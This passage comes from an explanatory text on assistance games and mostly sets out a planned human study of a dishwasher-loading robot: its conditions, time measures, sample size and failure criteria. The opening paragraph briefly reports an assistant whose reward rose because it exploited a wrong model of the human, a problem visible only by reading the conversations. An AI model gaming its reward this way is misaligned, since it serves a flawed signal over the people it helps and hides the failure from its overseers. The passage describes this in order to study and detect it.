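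The final tests used the standard, cooperative customer again, and no real people took part. The stricter customer removed one weakness the researchers had noticed, but others may remain. In assistance-game terms, the assistant had found a good response to a wrong model of the human. Someone has to read the conversations to notice this, because a rising reward doesn't reveal it.

### A test for the dishwasher assistant

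Researchers could test the central claim directly with a robot that helps load a dishwasher. In the plan below, each participant would do one load a day for four weeks.

Before the robot arrives, every participant loads the same dishes alone several times. This shows how they like it done and how consistent they are. The researchers use these loads to recruit two equal groups, one whose habits resemble the robot's training data and one whose habits don't. Each person then spends a week in each of four conditions, in a balanced order:

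| Week | Starting point | Learns from corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | – |
| Start only | trained on many households | no |
| Learning only | none | yes |
| Both | trained on many households | yes |

The robot forgets the person at the start of every week. The researchers use the first load to measure how well it helps someone it doesn't know, and the next four to measure how well it learns. For the last two loads, the person follows a new rule written on a card, such as sorting the plates by owner instead of size. The card lets the researchers know exactly when the goal changed, though following a card isn't a real change of mind. The person also gets the card in the week they work alone, since an unfamiliar rule may slow people down even without the robot. On one extra day, a human helper who doesn't know the person's habits takes the robot's place.

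The main measure is the person's time, from the first dish until they say the rack is right, including any time they spend watching, waiting and correcting. The researchers also count moves and corrections, and separately record how long the person waits for the robot. Participants rate each helper, and later judge photographs of the finished racks without knowing which week they came from. That would show whether people saved time by accepting a worse load. At the end, everyone loads the dishwasher alone once more. If their arrangement has moved toward the robot's usual one, corrections may have fallen partly because people adapted to the robot.

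The number of participants depends on the smallest saving worth detecting. Suppose that is one minute per load, and that the differences between a person's weeks have a standard deviation of two minutes. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 34 people, or 36 to have equal numbers in each order. The group with unusual habits needs another 36, so the study needs 72 people in total. Simulated users can help the researchers choose settings and find faults beforehand, but they can't replace human participants.

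The researchers should write down in advance which results would count against the robot. If the version with both features saves less than a minute compared with the person working alone, it has failed, even if people like it. The claim that an assistant needs both features would be weakened if a simpler version did just as well. If the learning-only robot comes within a minute of the full version on the first load, the good starting point doesn't help enough to justify including it. The same is true of learning if the start-only robot comes that close on the later loads and after the change of rule, even for people with unusual habits.

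A wide margin of error could make two robots look equal when they aren't, so the whole confidence interval has to lie within that minute. With 36 people and the same spread, the interval would extend about 0.7 minutes on either side of the average. The researchers should also apply the test to each group separately. A robot that saves the first group four minutes per load but adds two minutes for the group with unusual habits would still save a minute on average over all 72 people.
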